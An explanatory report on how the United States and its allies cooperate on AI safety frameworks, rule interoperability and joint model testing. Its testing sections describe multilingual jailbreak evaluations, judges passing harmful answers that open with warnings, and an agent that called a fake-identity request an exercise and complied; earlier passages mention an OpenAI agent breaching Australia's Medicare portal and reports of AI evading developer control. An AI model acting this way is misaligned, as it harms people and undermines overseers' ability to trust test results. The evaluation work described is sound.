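# Cooperation between the United States and its allies on AI safety frameworks, talent and learning from incidents

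## Who cooperates on AI safety, and why

Cooperation on AI safety between the United States and its allies means testing advanced AI systems together, making their rules for developers compatible, lending each other experts and telling each other when something goes wrong. Nearly all of it is voluntary, and it took its present shape after November 2023, when the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The main partners of the United States are the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Japan and Australia. Most of the leading developers are American companies, so an ally that wants to examine a new model before its release usually has to ask an American firm.

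"Safety" covers a wide range of harms in the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, from hiring software that marks down women's résumés to pathogens designed with AI. The government institutes work mostly on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Frontier models, frameworks, evaluations and incidents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time, such as the newest models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *Dispatch from Bletchley Park* (Andrijanič and Lawler, 2023) reports that the Bletchley summit used almost the same definition. Because the definition is relative, a model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does.

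A safety framework is a written set of risk thresholds, tests and safeguards. In its framework, a company might commit to withholding a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus until its filters reliably block that help. Governments write frameworks too. The White House finished a voluntary one for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

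An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. NIST, the standards agency of the US Commerce Department, lists an April 2026 evaluation by its AI center of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares this kind of work to car safety testing. The American road-safety agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Federal AI evaluators, by contrast, need the developer's consent to test any model that is not yet public, and the standards they help to write are voluntary.

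An incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) collects several real cases, including arrests of the wrong people because facial recognition software matched the wrong face. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) might try to delete a hospital's records, but a permission check stops it. These are working definitions, and others are in use. The Future Society's (2026) report on an expert roundtable lists inconsistent and unclear definitions of "AI incidents" as its first finding. This matters because two governments that count different things cannot usefully compare their totals.

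### The bodies and their powers

Most of the bodies involved can test and advise but cannot order a developer to do anything. The main exception is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

| Body | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| US CAISI (the AI center at NIST) | Test models by agreement with developers, draft voluntary standards, advise | Regulate, or compel a developer to hand over a model |
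| UK AISI (the AI Security Institute) | Test models, before release where developers agree, and advise ministers | Compel access to a model |
| EU AI Office | Demand documents, evaluate models, pursue fines under the EU AI Act | Supervise models that nobody offers in the EU |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research, test, advise | Regulate or compel |
| The Network (ten members' institutes and agencies, which compare ways of measuring AI) | Develop shared methods | Bind its members or any developer |
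| OECD (a body of mostly rich democracies) | Agree principles and definitions, gather evidence | Enforce them |
| G7 (seven large advanced economies, with the EU) | Agree political commitments and codes of conduct | Enforce them |
| Developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI) | Decide who sees an unreleased model, where no law decides it for them | Opt out of the laws that do apply |

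The American center has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026), and by mid-October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December. "US CAISI" remains the most convenient label, and the "US" distinguishes the center from Canada's institute, which has the same initials.

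The center's stated duties have changed much less than this suggests, at least since 2025. SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, reproduced the list of duties after the first renaming. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches it almost line for line, with "SI" in place of "AI". Both include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national security risks and help with voluntary standards.

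The bigger change is in who directs the staff. The Trump administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, two former officials described a wider, informal arrangement in which the center's staff report to a White House office, according to ABC News. ABC News also reported that the center had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. However, NIST lists a guide to incident readiness issued under the center's newest name, so either the center never stopped publishing entirely or it has since resumed.

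UK AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, and that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations. UK AISI's main weakness is that developers can stop cooperating. In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The government would then no longer depend on companies' goodwill, but companies might be less open with a government that can punish them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping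 a delicate balance between its access to developers and the growing calls for regulation.

In the United States, the states hold most of the power to compel AI developers to act. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical. The German Marshall Fund therefore advises European officials to build ties with the state offices in California and New York as well as with Washington.

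### Where the idea came from

The usual starting point is a pair of papers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Neither paper contains quite a plan for allies to pool their AI research and accident data, though the two may seem to when read together.

*Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020) is mainly about rivalry with China and Russia, and about how democracies can keep authoritarian governments from shaping AI. The ten initiatives in its summary include a good deal of what later became safety cooperation: joint research on ways to verify complex control systems, workshops and networks for AI researchers, and common standards for testing. They also include a pool of non-sensitive government datasets, such as weather records, disease statistics and navigation data from self-driving cars. The pool was meant to give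 allied researchers more material to work with, and the summary doesn't mention pooling reports of accidents.

In the second paper, which is entirely about AI accidents, Arnold and Toner describe how a system can malfunction on unfamiliar inputs, pursue a goal subtly different from the one its designers intended, or run in a way that people cannot monitor or control. They recommend that the US government consider a repository of accident reports, modelled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database. To get companies to contribute, the government could protect commercial secrets in the reports, set a common format or make some disclosures mandatory. They also want more money for safety research and a national testbed, a shared platform for stress-testing AI systems.

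All of that is domestic. Their recommendation on working across borders is a single paragraph that names research alliances, the International Organization for Standardization and the OECD as places to collaborate. It also raises the possibility of working with China, which faces the same accident risks. An allied pool of accident reports would be a natural next step from the two papers, but neither proposes one.

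Other American groups were arguing more broadly for alliances at the same time. The NSCAI, a federal commission on AI and national security, held that the United States could not counter the technological ambitions of authoritarian rivals on its own. The Belfer Center at Harvard reviewed more than 260 documents on AI work between the United States and the EU, and recommended joint research and exchanges of talent. It also found that American partners had links to only 2% of the AI-related projects in Horizon 2020, the EU's main research programme at the time.

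### The case for cooperating and the case against

The argument for cooperating because of accidents has held up better than most of the geopolitical arguments. Arnold and Toner pointed out that when many users rely on one model, a single error can do damage in many places at once, much as a flaw in Microsoft Windows exposes thousands of computers. A frontier model is an extreme case because it serves users in dozens of countries. A failure in one country is therefore unusually good evidence of what could happen in another, provided that somebody shares the information. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government only heard of it in September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

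Cost is another reason to cooperate. A serious test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs specialists, secure computers and months of preparation, but a second government can then use the test for far less than the first one paid. These savings matter because budgets are limited. US CAISI receives $10 million a year, which ABC News put at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Skilled staff are even scarcer than money. UK AISI has recruited strong technical staff on salaries below private-sector levels, but few governments can count on doing the same. In 2020 the Belfer Center was already describing a severe drain of European AI experts, some of them to the United States.

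But sharing also increases the risk of leaks, because each additional government that handles an unreleased model, or a list of its weaknesses, is another place from which a spy or a careless employee could leak it. Early advocates of alliances took this risk seriously. The first initiative in *Agile Alliances* is to stop sensitive technical information from escaping, and the partners it names for that job include Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia, the same countries that would be sharing the secrets. The seriousness of the risk depends on what is shared. A general warning that a type of safeguard fails reveals much less than access to the model, although even a warning can help attackers if it gets out before the developer has fixed the flaw.

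A second objection is that safety rules slow down whoever is ahead. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Americans have a particular reason to worry, since rules made in Brussels or London fall largely on American companies. This is a reasonable argument against some kinds of shared regulation, but a much weaker one against shared testing, which obliges nobody to do anything. Compatible rules could even save companies money by letting one set of documents satisfy several governments. Work on compatible rules had begun before Bletchley. Andrijanič and Lawler noted that American and EU officials had agreed on 65 common definitions of AI terms by November 2023.

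Shared errors are a subtler problem. If ten institutes adopt the same test and it misses a danger, all ten will miss it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Separate tests guard against this but lose some of the savings from sharing. Relying on a partner's findings carries a similar risk. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that White House influence could lead US CAISI to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. An ally that had stopped doing its own tests would then be relying on distorted findings. Others in the same story think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

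CSET conceded early on that alliances bring inefficiencies and risks, but judged that neglecting alliances would be worse. That judgement looks sound for exchanging warnings and test methods, but it is harder to be sure about access to unreleased models because the possible loss is much larger.

### From 2021 to late 2026

Arnold and Toner published their proposals in July 2021. In November 2023, 28 signatories, including China, backed the Bletchley Declaration on AI. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and the Network first met that November. The political mood changed in 2025, and the British institute dropped "safety" from its name in February, followed by the American institute in June and the Network in December.

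Government action on AI accelerated in 2026. On 2 June President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for working with developers, as described in EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems evading their developers' control, he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing". In October the United States set up the Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force led by the Director of National Intelligence, and Britain sought powers over foreign developers. In early November US CAISI was still looking for a permanent director.

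## Making national safety rules compatible

A company that releases one model in both California and Europe must follow two sets of safety rules, and the White House adds expectations of its own. National rules are interoperable when one set of tests or documents can satisfy several of them, even if the rules differ. Governments have several ways to make their rules interoperable, ranging from easy to hard. The easiest is to agree on vocabulary, which a committee can do given time. They can also publish tables that match one rule's requirements to another's, or adopt common technical standards. The hardest is mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's test or certificate as its own, because it requires a government to let foreign officials make safety decisions on its behalf.

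### Vocabulary and matching tables

Shared definitions work well for technical terms. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 use close variants of it, so companies rarely have to argue over whether a product counts as AI in one place but not the other. Definitions that determine who must do what are much harder to share. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American state bills reserve "catastrophic risk" for very large harms, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm. Legislators chose that difference, so a shared glossary can't remove it.

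The most organised attempt at a common vocabulary came from the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum of ministers and officials that the two sides set up in 2021. Its joint roadmap on trustworthy AI, from December 2022, asked experts to develop common terminology, cooperate on standards and measurement tools, and track existing and emerging risks. They delivered the 65 definitions in 2023 and a revised edition in April 2024. The rest of the roadmap depended on officials continuing to meet, but ministers held their last meeting under the Biden administration in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, and the second Trump administration did not revive the council. The glossary was never binding, and once the EU AI Act became law in summer 2024, the Act's own definitions took precedence in Europe.

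A "crosswalk" is a table that lists the individual requirements of different rules, with those on the same subject side by side and partial matches marked. A company can use it to see which of its existing documents it can also use for a second regulator. NIST has made crosswalks between its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and both the proposed EU AI Act and the OECD's principles. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) calls for similar tables covering the G7's principles and recent American executive orders.

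*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) has a table that matches the EU AI Act to NIST's framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It concludes that such tables let a company reuse evidence, but that an ISO certificate still does not establish compliance with the Act. It also found a mismatch that no table can fix. The Act classifies many systems by a list of uses, while NIST's framework judges a system by the risk it poses in its context, so the same system can be rated differently under each. Software that ranks job applicants can be high-risk under the Act because hiring is on the list, even if the company's own measurements suggest that the risk is low.

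A table also requires both texts to be public, and the American federal framework for testing frontier models is still secret. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the framework reportedly covers closed-source, state-of-the-art models that present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". European officials can't match their requirements to terms that American companies don't fully understand.

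### Common standards and mutual recognition

A common technical standard gives two governments one description of how to do something, such as run a test or secure a model, so they don't have to compare two. This is especially valuable in the EU, where a company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for the purpose is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. California asks large developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks. One good international standard could therefore count under both EU and California rules without a treaty between them. Britain and Canada also have a plan for interoperable standards.

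International standards struggle to keep up with AI because one commonly takes about three years to write, while developers replace their best models within months. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* found that general-purpose systems and agents are already outpacing all three instruments it compares. It also matters who writes the standards. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the head of the Super Intelligence Force, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Developers would then write the American standards themselves, and European regulators might reasonably hesitate to adopt them.

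Mutual recognition would save companies the most work, but it needs authorities that trust each other's competence and have assessments to recognise. This can take decades, as it did for medicines. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but they had to rewrite the arrangement in 2017, and the American regulator then assessed the inspectorates of the EU's member states one at a time. It finished in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement, even though inspectors broadly agreed on what a clean factory looks like.

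AI is far from that point. US CAISI tests models but doesn't certify them, and California issues no certificates either, so the EU has no American approval to accept. Many governments also lack the expertise to run serious tests, so they can't judge whether a partner ran one properly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a China-based organisation with foreign contributors, assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in evaluation and verification.

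A more modest version doesn't need negotiations. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. Any government could write a similar clause for a foreign rule it trusts, and withdraw the clause if that trust proved misplaced.

### Voluntary codes

While formal harmonisation stalled, governments and companies agreed on voluntary codes. The G7 published one in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima process, which Japan had started during its G7 presidency. The code lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and publishing their limitations. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is sensible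 for companies to give all the G7 governments one set of answers, but the OECD publishes the answers without checking them.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were narrower and have mattered more. Sixteen companies signed at first, rising later to 20. They promised to publish safety frameworks that define intolerable levels of risk, and to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those levels. Compliance was patchy, and by late 2025 about a dozen companies had published a framework. But legislators took up the idea. CSIS found four duties in all nine of the texts it compared: write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the model's risks and reduce them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, adds that the law inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

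The rules have converged mostly because companies and legislators borrowed from one another. This borrowing has produced more common ground than the Trade and Technology Council did, although nobody was responsible for making the borrowed parts compatible.

### The rules in late 2026

The table compares the present regimes on safety frameworks and closely related duties.

| Regime | Legal force | Who must comply | Safety framework | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
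|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Binding Act, with a voluntary Code as one way to comply | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Goes to the EU AI Office | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Six companies | Minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027 | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | None |
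| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Published | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | Published | Optional, with disclosure | $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's rules have the broadest scope. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce their risks and protect them from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The amendments the European Commission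 proposed in November 2025 dealt mostly with the timetable for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring software, and did not change the core safety duties for the largest models.

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission received in July 2025. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

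The American accord is much shorter, at two pages. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding.

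It also had no dates until early December, when the companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI) agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force. Each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due a month later, and the companies promised only to "aim" for a first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An ally could learn a good deal from the audits, but the four layers don't require anyone to show the results to a foreign government.

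State laws have more force. An executive order of December 2025 sought to restrict state AI laws, but as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes, overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. Their bigger weakness is vagueness. Under SB 53, a company can face penalties for breaking its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If a framework promises "appropriate" testing, a court will struggle to decide whether the developer fell short.

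### One risk assessment under three sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer wants to release a new model in the United States and the EU, and has signed both the Code of Practice and the accord. Its staff have tested whether the model helps novices plan a biological attack, can break into computer networks, or tries to escape human control. The file describes these tests and their results, the filters that block dangerous answers, how the company protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

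Under the order described in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the company can offer the model to the US government for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers mainly need the model. The company's file can help them decide what to test, but no public rule lets them use it in place of their own testing. The external auditor under the accord can use the file as evidence of whether the company's controls work.

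California requires the company to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases the model, and to disclose how far it used outside evaluators. The company may redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. For the EU, it sends the AI Office a fuller report on the model, which can include much of what it redacted in California. It also has to do some new work, because the Code covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out.

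| Part of the file | EU | US federal | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, cyber and loss-of-control tests | Reusable in full | Background for the government's own tests | Reusable as a public summary |
| Protection of the model's weights | Reusable | Evidence for the auditor | Reusable in the published framework |
| Study of harmful manipulation | Needed | No public requirement | Not needed |
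| Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Needs writing for the EU's wider list of harms | No published criterion | Needs writing for California's thresholds |

Testing is the most expensive part of the file and the easiest to reuse, while the final judgement is the hardest to reuse. Suppose the tests show that the model could help criminals shut down a regional power grid for two days, causing $300 million in damage and no deaths. That falls below California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, but it is clearly the kind of disruption that the EU counts. The company could reasonably send the same test results to both authorities, but it could not assume that a conclusion written for California would satisfy the EU.

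A sensible company would write the European report first and cut it down for California. This is a small example of the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt the strictest rules they face and apply them everywhere. The federal findings are harder to fit in. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an ally might have to rely on the companies' reports alone.

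### The Paris Declaration

The latest attempt to make national safety rules compatible is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026. It contains three commitments.

The signatories will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. Publishing in a standardised format is the most useful commitment for interoperability because it makes one government's results much easier for another to use.

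The signatories also accept responsibility according to their roles. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities and the risks they know of, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut down models under their control. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" allows one country to accept another's standard, although the text creates no procedure for doing so.

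The remaining commitment, to share information about serious incidents and set up early warnings, is worded more cautiously. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

The governments that signed the declaration are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Australia and the EU as a body did not sign either, although three EU members did. The signatories therefore do not include the EU AI Office or the American states, which hold most of the existing legal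 power over frontier developers.

The American absence matters a little less than it seems, because the accord and the declaration contain similar commitments for developers. Both call for outside evaluation and independent oversight inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents and could in principle use one auditor's work to meet both sets of commitments. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have made those commitments only to the White House, so the allies have less basis for holding them to account.

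### Weak rules and early mistakes

A common objection to harmonisation is that everyone ends up with the rules of the least willing participant. Some evidence supports this. CSIS found that the Seoul commitments, which needed the consent of many companies, were among the least demanding texts it compared, and that the most demanding American state bills failed while modest ones became law. Both California and New York considered mandatory outside evaluation and dropped it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Californian law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

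A common minimum doesn't prevent legislatures from going further, and several have. New York raised the penalties for repeat violations, and Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The objection that compatibility weakens safety rules applies much more strongly to a federal law that replaced state rules with something weaker, which the administration has sought, and to careless mutual recognition. If every authority had to accept every other's certificates, developers would take their models to the most lenient authority.

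The other worry is that governments will agree on rules too early and then be stuck with them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early can entrench ineffective policies and waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. Compute thresholds show how an early choice can last. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for reporting. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 adopted the same number that September. Training compute is easy to measure but is an imperfect guide to danger, partly because developers can now improve a model considerably by giving it more computing time to answer.

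Coordination makes such a mistake harder to fix, since several governments have to agree on the correction. The best response is to harmonise the parts that are easy to change. Common report formats and test descriptions can have version numbers and expiry dates, while each government keeps its own thresholds and its own power to act. Some laws already allow for revision. The EU can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, and SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

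## Joint research and testing

A shared format for reporting evaluations is useful only if results from different laboratories are comparable, and often they aren't. Two competent teams can put the same questions to the same model and report scores several points apart. A government that wants to rely on an ally's test needs to know whether a difference in scores comes from the model or from the testing. The Network has worked mainly on this problem since 2024.

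### Why two laboratories get different results

Before running a test, testers decide how to word the question, whether to include worked examples, and whether to ask the model to reason step by step. For an agent, they also choose tools, such as a program for running code, and set a limit on how much text it may produce. Each of these choices can raise or lower the model's score.

The number of attempts matters because a language model's output is partly random, so it can solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on any one attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Two laboratories could therefore truthfully report 30% and 97% for the same model and task if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

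Testers also have to mark the answers. Software can easily check a number if it can find it in the model's reply. For longer answers, testers often use another language model as a "judge", which is fast but makes mistakes. Testing in different languages adds more variation, because a translated question may be harder than the original or may ask about something that is illegal in one country and legal in another.

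These differences become serious when a safety framework ties a decision to a test result. If a company promises to withhold any model that solves half of a set of hacking tasks, allowing ten attempts per task instead of one could determine whether the model is released. Allies therefore need a common testing method before they can use each other's results.

### One exercise, step by step

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In October and November 2024, just before its first meeting in San Francisco, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint trial. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the trial.

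The three teams chose Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, so they did not have to request access or protect confidential information. One of their tests was GSM8K, a public set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. They knew it was probably too easy to reveal much about a modern model, but they wanted to see whether three laboratories could get the same result.

The American, British and Singaporean testers all gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. The Americans and Singaporeans used the same examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The American and British margins of error were about half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the 6.5-point gap between the American and Singaporean scores.

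The teams, which met every week, exchanged their code and the model's full replies and read through them together. They traced the gap to different limits on reply length and differences in how the software extracted the final answer. A model can reason correctly and still get no credit if the limit cuts off its reply or the software looks for the answer in the wrong place. After the teams fixed the problem, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, with no change to the model.

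A reading test called SQuAD2.0 produced a gap that nobody could fix. It mixes ordinary questions about a text with questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gives):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team used basic instructions with no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. All three scores are valid. The British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, while the American score shows what the model can do when someone prompts it carefully. The American approach usually makes more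 sense for testing dangerous abilities, because an attacker will also put effort into prompting.

The American team also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had written the worked examples in English for every language, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, and they used them in their next exercise.

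### Testing in ten languages

The Network has published two larger exercises since the pilot, and the second had two parts. Nine of the ten members took part in both. The United States is not listed as a participant in either, although the hacking tests used software that US CAISI wrote.

| Published | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, general knowledge | Gaps of 6.5 points from settings and 9.4 from prompts |
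| February 2025 | Singapore, with some separate runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable on average |
| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | One open and one closed model, both unnamed | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages | Average pass rates of about 46% and 23% |
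| July 2025, hacking | UK, EU, Australia | Two open models, both unnamed | 119 hacking puzzles | The choice of puzzles mattered more than any setting |

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the language exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts about violent and non-violent crime, privacy and intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", or attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore ran the two models in all ten languages and had a third model judge the answers. Each institute then had people check the answers in the languages it knew.

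Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points of the English results. Jailbreaks were the biggest weakness. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of jailbreak attempts. On privacy, however, safeguards were weaker in English than in several other languages.

The judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would need. The judge passed the answer, but the human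 reviewer failed it. The 18.9% disagreement rate is larger than the 11-point gap between the two models' average scores, so a laboratory that relied on the judge alone could rank two models wrongly.

Translation caused problems as well. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that one copyright test used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping someone there copy the poem would not violate copyright. The institutes also tested most languages only once and had few reviewers for each, so the exact rankings deserve little weight. The exercise has still reached developers. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites it when explaining how safeguards can weaken outside English.

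### Testing agents

The exercise on agents was harder to run because the institutes had to translate software tools as well as questions. An agent could fail because a name had been changed in a task but not in the matching tool. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

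The agents did not necessarily do something harmful in the cases they failed. Some tasks were innocent requests with a hidden risk, such as posting a file of tweets when one of the tweets contained a password. An agent failed such a task if it posted the password, refused outright or couldn't work the tools. In the English-language tests, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and a more capable model could score higher without being more careful.

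Automated judges did worse in these tests than in the language exercise. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the two judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and both judges classed the request as harmless.

Some agents' replies also mentioned that the situation was artificial. When a user asked for a fake identity and an application for a US Social Security number, one agent called the task an exercise, advised using such simulations responsibly, and complied. The result is hard to interpret because the agent might have refused outside a test.

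In the hacking strand, agents attempted "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a system or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. The British, EU and Australian testers changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Somewhat to their surprise, most had little effect. When the testers took away one of the agents' main tools, the agents usually ran the same commands through another. The choice of puzzle set made a far bigger difference. The better model succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts on one set, Intercode, but only about a tenth on the other, Cybench.

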